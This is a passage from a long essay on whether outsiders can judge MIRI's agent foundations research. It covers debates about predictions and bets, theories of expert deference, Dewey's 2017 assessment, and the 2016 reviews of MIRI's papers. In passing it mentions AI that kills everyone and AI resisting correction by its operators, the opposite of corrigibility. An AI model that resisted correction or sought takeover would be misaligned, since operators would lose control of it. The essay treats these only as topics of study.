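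Following all one hundred people, including those who quit, would show that the number who approve is still ten. It would not remove every bias, because someone who has spent a year on a subject and made friends in it has reasons to think the year well spent. A better test would pay people to study the agenda for a fixed time, choosing them before anyone knew their opinions, and pay a similar group to study a rival agenda for just as long. If both groups became equally more favorable to the agenda they studied, exposure alone would explain the approval. Open Philanthropy's investigation partly resembled this test, since Dewey and the advisers studied MIRI's work because the funder needed an assessment. But they were very few, and some of them already knew MIRI well.

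The problem gets worse the more exposure to the work insiders require before someone can judge it. Hardly anyone will spend five years on research they think is worthless, so if five years is the requirement, almost everyone who meets it will be an admirer, whatever the quality of the work.

### Ngo's request for predictions

A fair rise in approval would still show only that informed people are impressed, and informed people can all be wrong. A better test is whether the ideas lead to correct predictions about agents. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, asked Yudkowsky about this in 2021 while they were discussing expected utility theory. The theory describes an agent that scores each possible action by multiplying the value of every outcome by its probability given that action and adding up the results. The agent then takes the action with the highest score. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently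 powerful AI to behave roughly like this, and much of his pessimism about controlling it depends on that expectation.

Yudkowsky thought that Ngo would need to do exercises to understand the idea as he did, though he didn't know quite how to prescribe them. One set might be to take a few dozen agents whose choices supposedly cannot fit the theory and work out how to drain each of them of money. For example, someone who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples will pay a cent to swap an apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to get the apple back. This again appeals to inferential distance, but a skeptic could try the exercises.

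Ngo asked for successful predictions instead. Yudkowsky replied that there weren't many, because people had already worked out most of the theory's implications by common sense. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which implies that people will enjoy sex. No other theory of the mind specifically implies this, he argued, yet people dismiss it as something they already knew. His own examples were also common sense. People want some things more than others, and they will look for a way around a regulation that stops them from making money.

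Ngo did not think this was enough. Evolutionary theory had also led to predictions that nobody had thought of before, and he expected the same from any theory as deep as Yudkowsky took this one to be. He said that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits data they have already seen, and that advance predictions are about the only reliable protection. Yudkowsky answered that natural selection and human beings were the only two major examples of general optimization to learn from, and that anyone who refused to reason from them would end up relying on some other theory without admitting it. He said he had already lowered his confidence to allow for the missing predictions, and asked whether Ngo had held Christiano's essay arguing for gradual AI progress to the same standard.

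Asking for one standard is fair, but it doesn't produce the missing evidence. In the discussion that followed, Ngo explained that he was asking what other people should believe if they didn't have time to absorb and check Yudkowsky's intuitions, not telling Yudkowsky to distrust them himself. An insider may have excellent private grounds for a belief that an outsider can't use.

Yudkowsky thought that Ngo was lumping together two kinds of ideas. Newton's theory of gravity is a claim about the world that can be used to predict a new planet, whereas calculus is a tool that Newton could reasonably use without first showing that it predicts planets. On this view, we should ask how anyone knows that real AI systems will come close enough to the abstraction of expected utility. That seems right, but this connection still needs evidence, and Ngo doubted whether anything more than vague intuition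 linked the mathematics to cases outside a few artificial settings.

The researcher John Wentworth responded with a prediction about bacteria. A bacterium that can turn substance A into B and B back into A should not run both reactions at once if the cycle burns energy. Wentworth generalized this to the cell's whole metabolism, predicting that every substance can be given a value such that the cell suppresses any reaction that uses up more value than it produces. If biologists found an exception, he would first suspect that the reaction did something useful that they had overlooked. If they looked and found no such use, he would count the exception as very strong evidence against the theory. Lakatos would have approved, because this explanation is itself a prediction that can fail. Ngo called the example very useful and wanted more like it. Wentworth knew of no experiments testing the prediction.

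Yudkowsky's one forecast to Ngo about AI itself was that a large neural network trained until it solved many novel problems would tend to assign weights to outcomes and likelihoods, and would roughly multiply the two when dividing limited resources between plans. Networks that solve novel problems now exist, so researchers can test the forecast.

### The reluctance to bet

In a later conversation, Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to find something they would predict differently. Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky had made any predictions, between about 2008 and 2015, of what AI would be able to do before it reached human-level generality. Yudkowsky said that none especially came to mind and that his model did not normally yield such predictions.

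Ngo then proposed an experiment in which people of below-average ability would study an economics textbook for a month, then compete with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at answering questions. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 had not learned from textbooks, and that rearranging other people's sentences had little to do with doing science. Ngo asked about AI systems that wrote scientific papers and got good reviews. Yudkowsky's view didn't rule those out either, since he put little trust in the reviewers. Ngo found this position reasonable but noted that it made it harder to find predictions on which the two disagreed.

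Yudkowsky was vague partly for reasons unrelated to the theory. He had specific ideas about how someone might build a very capable AI, and he thought publishing them would be harmful if they were right. Withholding them may be prudent, but outsiders then have to take part of the case on trust.

In the same series of conversations, Yudkowsky kept suggesting that reality tended to surprise people like Christiano. Christiano thought this was nonsense and tried to get Yudkowsky to bet on anything he liked. After many hours, they agreed on little more than a bet about when AI would succeed at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, later complained that this was only weakly related to their disagreement, and that his own attempt to arrange a bet with Soares had gone nowhere. He contrasted this with his experience of shard theory, an account of how training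 shapes an AI's values. One experimental result had immediately made him stop believing it, until he noticed that he had read the data backwards.

A defender of Yudkowsky replied that it can be easier to predict where something will end up than how it will get there. Physics lets someone predict that people will one day send a probe to the Moon, but not when, or what rockets will be able to do in five years. Such cases are common. Anyone can predict that an ice cube in hot tea will melt without being able to predict its path around the cup. So Yudkowsky could be right about where AI is heading and still have no prediction about next year to bet on.

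But if Yudkowsky can foresee only the final outcome, he can't also claim that events along the way keep proving him right, which was the claim Christiano wanted to bet on. They can't wait for the outcome to settle the argument either, because Yudkowsky expects AI to kill everyone. His best offer was to bet against a batch of Christiano's forecasts. Christiano expected smooth progress and could list what it would look like, while Yudkowsky expected jumps without knowing where they would occur. Turner objected that only Christiano would risk being proved wrong. That is true if Yudkowsky merely grades the list, but if they fixed the odds in advance, either of them could lose.

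In a conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky did count evidence against his own view, calling one finding "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view over his. He also wrote that a report about EfficientZero, a program that had apparently learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, would, if true, falsify Christiano's view of the most advanced AI. But he made both judgments after seeing the results, so nobody could check whether his theory had led him to expect them.

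Yudkowsky told Ngo that he expected AI to kill everyone before companies commercialized self-driving cars. He soon called this incautious and suggested replacing "expect" with "would not be the least bit surprised if", or presenting the claim as a very tentative guess. Companies now sell driverless rides to the public, so the original forecast was wrong, but it is hard to think of anything that could have shown the hedged versions to be wrong.

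### The complaint against Altair

The 2021 arguments were about what one theory implies for future AI. The long comment under *Agent foundations*, Altair's 2025 essay, made a similar complaint about the research itself. The commenter wrote that if Altair couldn't see how experiments would be relevant, he had "precisely zero means" of finding out that his theories were wrong for the job. He could go on proving theorems correctly indefinitely without any of them mattering to AI.

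The commenter then posed a dilemma. People and current AI models are both partly like agents. If a theory of agency applies to either, researchers can easily test it on them. If it applies to neither, it is hard to see why it should apply to the first very powerful AI systems, which Soares himself expects to be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal inside. A theory that fits only tidy agents might not apply to real systems until after the dangerous period was over.

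Altair answered that he had not meant to rule out all contact with reality. He worried constantly about whether his assumptions matched the world well enough. Once he had a theory that made strong claims, he would look for concrete ways to apply it, but after more than three years of work he wrote, "I don't even have one yet," and he would not be surprised to need a few more years. He told another critic, who had compared the field to string theory, that he wanted a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

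So Altair accepts the test and asks for time, which answers the charge that nothing could ever count against him. He may still be making excuses, depending on how long he keeps asking. Lakatos wanted critics to be lenient with young research programs, but he never said for how long. His friend Paul Feyerabend objected that a standard with no deadline gives no grounds for telling anyone to stop.

Cole Wyeth, another participant in the discussion, reported that he had used Solomonoff's theory of prediction to forecast that language models, with no special training, would be reasonably good at continuing sequences generated by random programs. They apparently were, though he called the link between theory and result very loose. His forecast was at least an advance prediction about real AI systems, but someone who had never heard of Solomonoff might also have expected a good general predictor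 to do well.

Ngo also wrote in the thread that his position had changed dramatically over the last few years, and that he now basically endorsed something very close to "rationality realism". This was his earlier name for a view he had criticized, that intelligence and rational agency have a neat general theory, much as physics does. If the appeal to distance is right, we would expect some well-informed skeptics to come around, as Ngo did. But Altair, in the same discussion, listed Ngo among the people who do agent foundations research, so Ngo had also become one of the insiders whose approval critics discount. Ngo did not mention in his comment any successful prediction that had changed his mind.

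## The middle view that outsiders can judge indirectly

Most people who need an opinion about agent foundations, such as donors deciding where to give and students choosing what to work on, will never study it for even a year. But people choose surgeons and mechanics without learning surgery or car repair, by asking whom others trust and how earlier patients and cars have fared. On a middle view, outsiders can judge agent foundations the same way. Even if only insiders can recognize progress, outsiders may be able to tell which insiders are reliable.

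### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. The novice has no opinion on the subject worth relying on and no time to become an expert. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that might help:

1. the arguments that each expert gives for one view and against the other;
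2. agreement from other experts;
3. assessments by people qualified to judge expertise, including degrees and other credentials;
4. interests or biases that might distort what an expert says;
5. the experts' track records.

The experts' arguments are less useful than they look, because a novice usually can't tell whether the premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. But the novice may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, which is some evidence that the first knows more. For example, someone who has never studied expected utility theory can still see that Ngo asked Yudkowsky for successful predictions and got very few. Goldman warned, however, that quick, smooth answers may show only that an expert has practiced debating.

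Novices can often find out who pays an expert, which can reveal a bias. Goldman cited an analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to spot. If researchers get used to overstating their evidence when they ask for funding, a novice who consults several of them will hear the same exaggeration from each. This worry applies to MIRI's staff, who depended on donors who believed in their agenda, and equally to alignment researchers with rival agendas to fund.

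Goldman thought that track records might be the best evidence, because novices can later easily check some claims that they couldn't assess when an expert made them. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone outside there that day will know. An expert who repeatedly gets such questions right, when a guess would almost certainly fail, must know something that novices don't. Novices then have some reason to trust the people that expert has trained or recommends, too. Insiders in agent foundations have little such track record, because their most important claims concern AI far more capable than any that existed when they made them.

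### When another supporter adds nothing

Goldman showed that twenty researchers calling a result important may be no better evidence than one researcher doing so. If a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, a novice who has already heard from the guru learns nothing more from the followers.

The general point takes a little probability. Let H be the claim that a result is important, let X be the event that one expert believes H, and let Y be the event that a colleague believes it too. The strength of X as evidence is its likelihood ratio, P(X | H) / P(X | not H), which measures how much more probable the expert's belief is if H is true than if H is false. Learning that the colleague agrees multiplies this by another ratio:

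P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)

If the colleague is just as likely to agree with the expert when the expert is wrong as when the expert is right, this ratio is 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. This is true even if the colleague agrees with the expert only 40% of the time.

Suppose an expert accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, so the expert's acceptance of a claim has a likelihood ratio of 4. If a loyal colleague accepts 90% of whatever the expert accepts, true or false, the colleague's agreement leaves the ratio at 4, and so does agreement from ten such colleagues. But if a colleague checks the expert's reasons, and accepts 90% of the true claims the expert accepted and 30% of the false ones, that colleague's agreement raises the ratio to 12. Agreement from people who got an idea from someone else can therefore add substantial evidence, provided they would probably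 have caught a mistake.

In *The problem of graceful deference*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2025), a co-author of *Logical Induction*, gives an example from his own work in agent foundations. In 2016, if someone asked why he worked on decision theory, he would say that it might reveal what kinds of agents are possible, and so how to set an AI's values. He believed this, but he now wishes he had said that he was doing it mainly because Yudkowsky was, and because it seemed interesting and he knew math.

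Benson-Tilsen's support for the choice of problem isn't independent evidence, because his view on that came from Yudkowsky. His opinion of the proofs in *Logical Induction* carries separate weight, since he could check them himself. Insiders may be reliable judges of whether each other's theorems are correct but not of whether the agenda is important.

Outsiders should discount critics' opinions in the same way. Goldman pointed out that two people in the same field often share influences even if neither has directly swayed the other. The main alternative to MIRI's agenda was to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, and Dewey acknowledged that his hopes for it came largely from Christiano's writing. Christiano was also one of the advisers whose opinion of MIRI's work Dewey relied on, so Dewey's judgment was not fully independent of his advisers' either.

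### Neighbors and islands

In *The Republic of Science* (1962), the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi explained how science can keep common standards even though no scientist understands more than a tiny part of it. Scientists can usually judge work in the fields next to their own, and scientists in those fields can judge work a little further away. Chains of people who can assess their neighbors' work therefore connect fields as distant as astronomy and medicine. A novice who trusts one part of this network has some reason to trust the rest.

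Scientists in this network can be harsh, and Polanyi thought they had to be. In 1947 Lord Rayleigh, a distinguished physicist, published simple experiments in which hydrogen atoms seemed to give a metal wire astonishing amounts of energy. The physicists Polanyi asked found no fault with the experiments, but they didn't believe the result or think the work was worth repeating. As far as Polanyi could tell, they lost nothing by ignoring it. He admitted that scientific opinion sometimes suppresses original work for a time, but he accepted this as necessary to keep out cranks. So a reviewer who finds no error in a MIRI paper and still doesn't care about it isn't necessarily being unfair.

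*Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, by C. Thi Nguyen, describes subjects that such chains don't reach. Nguyen calls a subject a "cognitive island" if people need expertise in it to recognize expertise in others. This happens when the subject has no test whose results a novice can read and no link to another field that has one. Particle physics is not an island because, although novices can't tell good particle physics from bad, nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can tell whether a reactor works. Nguyen considers morality and art the most likely islands.

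People with some skill can still find advisers on an island who know more than they do. If a student, on reflection, keeps preferring an adviser's arguments to their own, the student has good reason to think the adviser knows more. But people whose judgment is badly off will pick advisers with the same fault, who will make it worse. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen even if nobody is lazy or dishonest. The two sides of a dispute on an island also can't settle it by asking the experts, because they will trust different ones. They might do better if they agreed on a judge in advance. Soares took a step in that direction when he named Scott Aaronson as someone who would probably see why the two papers on logical uncertainty are interesting.

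Agent foundations borders on logic, learning theory and decision theory, so it isn't completely cut off from outside judgment. Polanyi's picture fits judgments of correctness well, as the review of the delays proof showed, but it fits judgments of significance less well because specialists in each neighboring field understand only the part of the work closest to their own.

A field also doesn't gain credibility just by using results from a respected field. Agent foundations uses results from logic, but astrologers use astronomers' tables of the planets, and that doesn't make astrology more credible. Nuclear engineers vouch for particle physics by using its results successfully. The link that Nguyen describes would exist for agent foundations if people in other fields came to rely on its results.

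Dewey looked for something close to this: a case in which a theory that completely describes some aspect of ideal reasoning, starting from a few axioms, had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real AI system. He found none, although two very accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration. Soares answered that machine learning researchers had benefited from Bayesian justifications, which derive methods from the rules for updating probabilities on evidence. He expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help in a similar way. The Bayesian example shows that a theory of reasoning can gain this kind of support from practice, but MIRI's theories did not yet have it.

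Agent foundations is therefore close to an island when it comes to relevance. Nguyen calls such fields cognitive swamps, and suggests high finance before the mortgage crash as an example because outsiders found it so hard to check. But Nguyen's islands have experts, whereas neither insiders nor outsiders have been able to learn which parts of agent foundations help, because nobody has yet used it to make a very powerful AI safe.

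### Dewey's argument from the lack of advocates

Dewey's 2017 assessment of highly reliable agent design is the fullest attempt to judge the field by indirect evidence. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying and that some plausible mistakes in designing an advanced AI would be catastrophic. But the work had won fewer strong advocates among AI researchers than he would have expected if it were very promising.

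Dewey inferred that the work was less likely to be good basic science of AI, because he thought a reasonable number of outside researchers would recognize good basic science even if it wasn't to their taste. He also inferred that the work was less likely to apply to AI systems like those of the time, because researchers would take more interest in a theory that helped them understand what they were building.

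The silence is stronger evidence the more people had looked at the work. Most AI researchers had probably never read a MIRI paper, and they would have been silent whether the work was good or bad. Nearly all the evidence therefore comes from the external reviewers and Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers. Dewey called the advisers' assessment probably the biggest single piece of evidence on this point. He wasn't sure how many advocates it would take to change his mind, and said it would depend a lot on who they were and why they were interested. Goldman's account supports that answer, because one person persuaded independently can be stronger evidence than ten who follow someone else.

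The inference about applicability is limited. Much of Dewey's remaining hope for the work came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different from the systems of 2017. If researchers ignore a theory because it doesn't fit what they are building, their neglect is little evidence about that possibility.

Dewey also considered whether social barriers could explain the silence. MIRI was outside academia, and its researchers wrote about their work and motives in ways unfamiliar to most academics. He thought these barriers explained some of the lack of interest, and that they were the main explanation in another case he knew of.

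### Philosophers and MIRI's decision theory

That case was decision theory, where Dewey was fairly sure that MIRI had taken a very significant step forward in the philosophy, though few professional philosophers had become advocates of the work. His confidence came mostly from conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had evaluated it seriously. He also knew of no good objections, and he gave a little weight to his own assessment, which he would have discarded if the other evidence had pointed the other way.

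Under functional decision theory, which MIRI developed, agents choose the output of their decision procedure that would have the best results, counting everything that depends on that procedure, including other people's predictions of it. Suppose a blackmailer who is very good at predicting people threatens to reveal a ruinous secret unless the victim pays $1. On causal decision theory, a leading theory among philosophers, the victim should pay, because paying prevents the ruin. On functional decision theory, the victim should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people who would refuse.

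In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz, who works on decision theory, explained why the theory had trouble catching on. He had refereed a paper about it by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal. He thought the paper made a significant point but fell short in its clarity, treatment of the existing literature and argument. He recommended major revisions, but the editors, who had already seen one round of major revisions, rejected the paper.

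Unclear writing and neglect of the literature are communication problems, so this partly supports Dewey. But Schwarz also thinks the theory is wrong, for reasons unrelated to style. It requires an agent to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give. Anything follows from a mathematical falsehood by the ordinary rules of proof, and Yudkowsky and Soares did not explain how to work out what would follow instead, which they acknowledged as the theory's main open question.

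William MacAskill also argued against the theory in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), while stressing his respect for its developers. One of his examples, which the essay *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* quotes, involves two calculators that are identical except that one shows a minus sign exactly when the other doesn't. Whether they run the same algorithm depends on what the sign means to their users. MacAskill concluded that there is no objective fact about which physical processes run the same algorithm, and functional decision theory needs such a fact.

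Some of the social barriers have since come down. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) presented the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, and Levinstein is an academic philosopher. If barriers had been the main problem, philosophers would probably have started adopting the theory. According to *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, no academic decision theorist accepts it, not even Levinstein. That essay is openly hostile and gives an impression rather than survey results. Still, publication in a good journal doesn't contradict the essay's claim, since Schwarz remarked that published papers rarely convince him either.

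Decision theory is therefore a weaker example of hidden merit than it seemed in 2017. Dewey had called it the most convincing reason he knew to discount researchers' lack of interest, and he may still have been right that the theory is important. Schwarz agreed that the paper made a significant point, and a theory can advance a subject without being true.

It is also doubtful how much the philosophers' verdict should count. Schwarz conceded that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares could prove their judgment about blackmail from neutral premises. Nguyen would expect such an impasse on an island, and he suspected that philosophy might be one. AI researchers can often test an idea by building something, so their indifference to a theory should carry more weight than philosophers' indifference, at least where the theory applies to something they can build.

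### Whether the same excuse works for agent design

Dewey did not think this excuse applied to AI researchers. He knew of no group of them who had seriously evaluated agent design and been convinced, as a few philosophers had been by decision theory. The external reviewers had described the papers' questions, conclusions and intended bearing on AI risk thoughtfully and, as far as he could tell, accurately. Some had found one paper novel and impressive. If social or communication problems had shaped their opinions, he would have expected cruder and more dismissive reviews. He had talked far more with the advisers, and was more confident that their views came from technical knowledge and research taste.

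Accurate reviews are good evidence against prejudice but weaker evidence against inferential distance, because a reviewer can summarize a paper correctly without knowing what makes it interesting alongside another one. Dewey himself had trouble identifying MIRI's reasons. The detailed arguments that he and his colleagues drafted didn't seem to capture them, so he settled for the simple argument that without a satisfying account of how an AI should reason, its designers will probably make many mistakes, and even minor mistakes could be catastrophic.

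Soares called this a decent summary, with some corrections. But in the comments, Dewey and MIRI again misunderstood each other about whether MIRI chose its problems with particular failures in mind. MIRI explained that the failures it foresaw shaped all its priorities, but that it expected work on each problem to help with many of those failures. If this was still unclear to Dewey after more than 100 hours of work, some of the advisers may have missed it too.

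Dewey also noted that AI researchers had taken an interest in other problems MIRI had proposed, including how to specify what an AI should value, and corrigibility, which means that an AI does not resist correction by its operators. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were publishing on these topics, and Stuart Russell, a co-author of the standard AI textbook, had made value alignment a central theme of his work. If MIRI's reputation or unusual style had put researchers off, it should have put them off these topics as well.

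This is a good argument against the idea that academics ignored the work because it came from MIRI. But the topics differ in how easy they are to explain. Almost anyone can see why an AI should let people switch it off, whereas the case for studying logical uncertainty takes several steps. If inferential distance were the obstacle, the easier topics would have caught on first, and they did. The comparison therefore can't distinguish that explanation from Dewey's, that the unpopular work was less promising. A fairer comparison would use work that was equally hard to explain but still won researchers over.

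### The costs of deference

Although the case for MIRI's work looked weak to Dewey, his respect for its researchers kept him from dismissing it. They were thoughtful and dedicated, and the institute had written about alignment in depth since 2001, when very few others did. Some of them were much more optimistic about the work than he was. He counted this heavily in the work's favor, and thought it would be wrong to treat the chance that they were closer to the truth as negligible.

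Like Soares's defense of MIRI's intuitions, this relies on a record of noticing a danger early, which is weak evidence about MIRI's choice of mathematics. The optimism should also carry less weight if few people reached it independently. If other researchers at MIRI chose their problems for the reason Benson-Tilsen gave, Dewey was deferring much more to Yudkowsky and perhaps one or two others than to a whole institute.

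Benson-Tilsen thinks such deference did harm. In his view, people worried about AI put too much effort into technical research and too little into convincing everyone not to build artificial general intelligence, partly because Yudkowsky had set that course. Because so many of them relied on one person's judgment, they made the same mistake, and their agreement looked like a considered consensus. In a follow-up, *Tools for deferring gracefully*, Benson-Tilsen added that deference cuts people off from a powerful source of motivation. He also warned of information cascades, in which people copy earlier choices instead of using their own evidence, so each new supporter adds less evidence than it seems.

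He accepts that people will defer, because nobody can become an expert on most of the questions that matter to them, but he wants them to admit when they are doing it. If researchers say they hold a view mainly because Yudkowsky does, a critic can examine Yudkowsky's reasons, whereas a critic who hears only that everyone agrees doesn't know whose reasons to examine.

Wei Dai, whose decision theory was a forerunner of MIRI's, objected that people who planned to spend their careers on AI risk could have become experts on the main strategic questions first. He listed mistakes by Yudkowsky that had seemed obvious to him at the time, including too much optimism about how quickly problems in decision theory would be solved. Benson-Tilsen replied that any one of the strategic questions could take a career, and that he had told dozens of newcomers to defer less. Dai's objection is strong when applied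 to professionals, but it doesn't help a donor who has a week to decide, and Goldman's novice is much more like that donor.

Another reader worried that arguments would be lost, since a community learns from seeing whether the best case for a position holds up, even if that case isn't why people believe it. Benson-Tilsen agreed that people should give both the real cause of their belief and the best argument they know.

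A third reader defended ignoring some arguments altogether. In the comic strip *Peanuts*, Lucy repeatedly promises to hold a football still for Charlie Brown, then pulls it away. The reader wrote that Charlie Brown would be rational not to kick even if he had a computer-checked proof that she would hold it this time. The physicists who ignored Rayleigh's experiments followed a similar rule. But people who applied it strictly would also have ignored the early warnings about AI risk, which came from people with little record of being right about such things.

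Dewey nearly met Benson-Tilsen's standard eight years before Benson-Tilsen stated it. He said which of his views came from Christiano, which from a few philosophers and which from respect for MIRI. Readers who think MIRI's optimism comes mostly from one person can therefore lower the floor Dewey set, and readers who think the advisers were too attached to deep learning can discount their doubts.

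## What the 2016 review of MIRI's papers showed

Dewey doubted agent design partly because few AI researchers strongly supported it, and he used the 2016 review as evidence. People with relevant expertise had reviewed MIRI's papers after reading them closely. Their reviews are the best available evidence on whether outsiders misunderstood the work or understood it and considered it a minor contribution.

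### How the review worked

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Three were finished papers. *Inductive Coherence* and *Asymptotic Convergence* were about logical uncertainty, and *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about theorem provers, programs that construct and check mathematical proofs. The fourth was *Optimal Predictors*, an unfinished draft on logical uncertainty by Vadim Kosoy. The fifth was logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up and wanted to keep confidential.

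Each of the four papers was reviewed by two of the four technical advisers and two external reviewers, except the theorem-prover paper, which had only one external reviewer because Open Philanthropy struggled to find people with the right background. That makes seven external reviews, although Open Philanthropy counted eight external reviewers. Dewey and Christiano reviewed logical induction after MIRI presented it to them. Staff and advisers then spent a day comparing their impressions.

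Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) contains five external reviews and four by advisers. It covers only the three finished papers, and one adviser did not give permission to publish.

External reviewers had to state each paper's questions and conclusions in their own words on the form before judging it. They then assessed its novelty and soundness, and how hard it would be for someone else to get similar results. The form's sample answers on difficulty ranged from a month of a graduate student's time to six months' work that only a few people in the field could do. Reviewers also had to say how much the results improved the understanding of good reasoning under deductive limits, and the form linked to MIRI's explanation of why it thought the results improved that understanding.

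Advisers answered different questions. They had to explain why MIRI thought a paper's subject mattered for AI risk, then say whether they agreed. Soares later commented on their explanations, which makes it possible to roughly separate understanding from agreement. He responded to 24 passages from the reviews in all, but he drafted his comments after Open Philanthropy had made its decision, so any corrections came too late to affect it.

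### Praise for the theorem-prover paper

Fallenstein and Kumar studied programs that update themselves. Suppose a program will install a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version should be able to do the same for its own successor, and so on. Kurt Gödel showed that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so the program can't just assume that whatever its own system proves is true. Fallenstein and Kumar instead let each version trust a slightly weaker system than its own. A program that must go through *n* updates starts by assuming that *n* extremely large infinite sets exist, and each new version assumes one fewer. They built this into HOL, a theorem prover based on higher-order logic.

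The external reviewer was impressed and knew of no one who had previously shown that a general-purpose system of this kind could support arbitrarily many levels of such reasoning. The reviewer estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project immediately, because it required rare skills in both logic and programming. Someone with those skills could probably finish the programming in well under a year, but planning the project took some conceptual leaps.

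The reviewer also noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried their method on an actual self-updating program and did not seem to have built a working proof checker inside HOL, which the intended use would require. Soares agreed with this overview. He said that Kumar's follow-up project was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development.

A stranger reviewed this technical paper on one of MIRI's characteristic subjects and showed no sign of lacking relevant background. The reviewer even explained why Gödel's theorem does not rule out the method. But the paper had advantages that the others lacked. It had appeared at a conference on theorem proving, one of its authors had contributed to the earlier work it built on, and it came with a working program.

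The two advisers who reviewed the paper also thought it was good research. One called it "a meaningful step forward" on the problem it addressed. The other thought it the most impressive of the MIRI papers they knew, but admitted being poorly qualified to judge. Both doubted that the problem would matter for real AI systems. The first expected that a system would avoid the difficulty if it judged its own reliability from evidence, as people do. The second expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb and use logic only where it helped. The first rated the paper about as promising as other AI safety research, and the second rated it less promising.

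Soares agreed with most of the first adviser's doubts, including that people probably won't be able to prove strong claims about the AI systems they build, and he did not think these advisers had missed the point. But he thought it would be harder than they expected to make very capable AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research had a better chance of changing what kind of AI arrives first. He expected those two differences to explain most of the gap between MIRI's priorities and the advisers'.

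If Soares is right about that, the advisers could have understood every theorem and still rated the papers' relevance low, so inferential distance in the mathematics explains little of those ratings. Inferential distance could still matter if Soares had long chains of reasoning behind his two beliefs, as he may have had. But those beliefs concern the future of AI, and so far the advisers' assumptions have held up better. They had agreed that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within twenty years, and deep learning has continued to drive the field. In a comment on *What just happened*, an August 2026 retrospective on AI alignment, an early contributor to agent foundations wrote that the research had little connection to aligning the AI systems now under development. Another commenter replied to a similar doubt that only a few people had ever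 seriously tried to find a physics-like theory of intelligence.

### Objections to the papers on logical uncertainty

The reviews of *Inductive Coherence* were less favorable. The first external reviewer found it clearly written and thought the theorems seemed correct, but saw little reason to care about them. The paper defines conditions that probabilities should meet, and the reviewer wanted to know why those were the right ones. The paper's algorithm had a doubly exponential running time, which would make it far too slow to use. Worse, someone who had to act on one of its probabilities after a short time would not know how far it was from its final value. The reviewer strongly suspected that no algorithm could work this out in general.

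This reviewer was working on a related subject, how to make decisions with limited computing power, and had looked quickly at two or three other MIRI papers with much the same reaction. The reviewer called the authors "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities", but was enthusiastic about the general area and warned readers to take the remark with a huge grain of salt.

These objections came from someone who understood the paper. Logical induction partly addressed the first objection, because it derives many of the desired properties from a single rule about betting. It did not address the complaint about acting after a short time, because its guarantees about speed are very weak. Soares replied to complaints about running time that the existing theories of ideal reasoning can't be computed at all, so a computable method counts as progress however slow it is.

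The second external reviewer was "not extremely impressed" but thought others might reasonably disagree. The reviewer wanted natural examples in which the algorithm gave sensible probabilities and earlier methods did not, and Soares agreed that the lack of them was a weakness. The reviewer also wanted the paper to state its main result more clearly, and may have misread it. According to the review, the paper's method was meant to give a probability of about 1/10 to the claim that a very distant digit of π is a 7, while also making the probabilities for all ten digits add up to 1. *Inductive Coherence* dealt only with logical relations, such as the requirement that the ten probabilities add up to 1. The other paper dealt with learning the 1/10.

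In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), Dewey judged the reviewers' descriptions accurate as far as he could tell, but this one seems to conflate the two abilities that MIRI was pleased to have separated, which is the sort of mistake MIRI had warned about. The mistake probably did not lower the reviewer's verdict, since the reviewer credited the paper with attempting more than it did and was still not very impressed. But someone who thinks one paper is attempting both tasks won't find it interesting that the two are hard to combine.

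The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* thought it better written than most conference papers, but mainly objected that it described how a system would reason eventually, whereas safety depends on what the system does after a limited amount of reasoning. A system that overlooked some pattern could still be safe if it was suitably uncertain. The adviser cited double Q-learning as an example of more promising work, because it corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate how good its situation is. Soares thought this was good research too, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help.

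When asked how the paper might turn out to matter for safety, the same adviser first raised the possibility that "I haven't understood this result and have misjudged it", and added, "I think this is very possible." This is the most direct support for MIRI's explanation in the published reviews. The adviser had thought about AI safety and knew MIRI's aims, so a reviewer without that background could certainly have misjudged the paper too.

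But the adviser had also read MIRI's blog post about the two papers, and wrote that MIRI's difficulty in reconciling its two notions of good reasoning was perhaps more interesting than the paper itself. The adviser was not very optimistic about this problem but could imagine it leading to something more exciting. It had already led to logical induction, though the adviser may not have known that. A near-outsider had therefore noticed what Soares considered important, with only a short blog post for help, but had underrated it, which fits the weak thesis better than the strong one.

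### Specialists on *Asymptotic Convergence*

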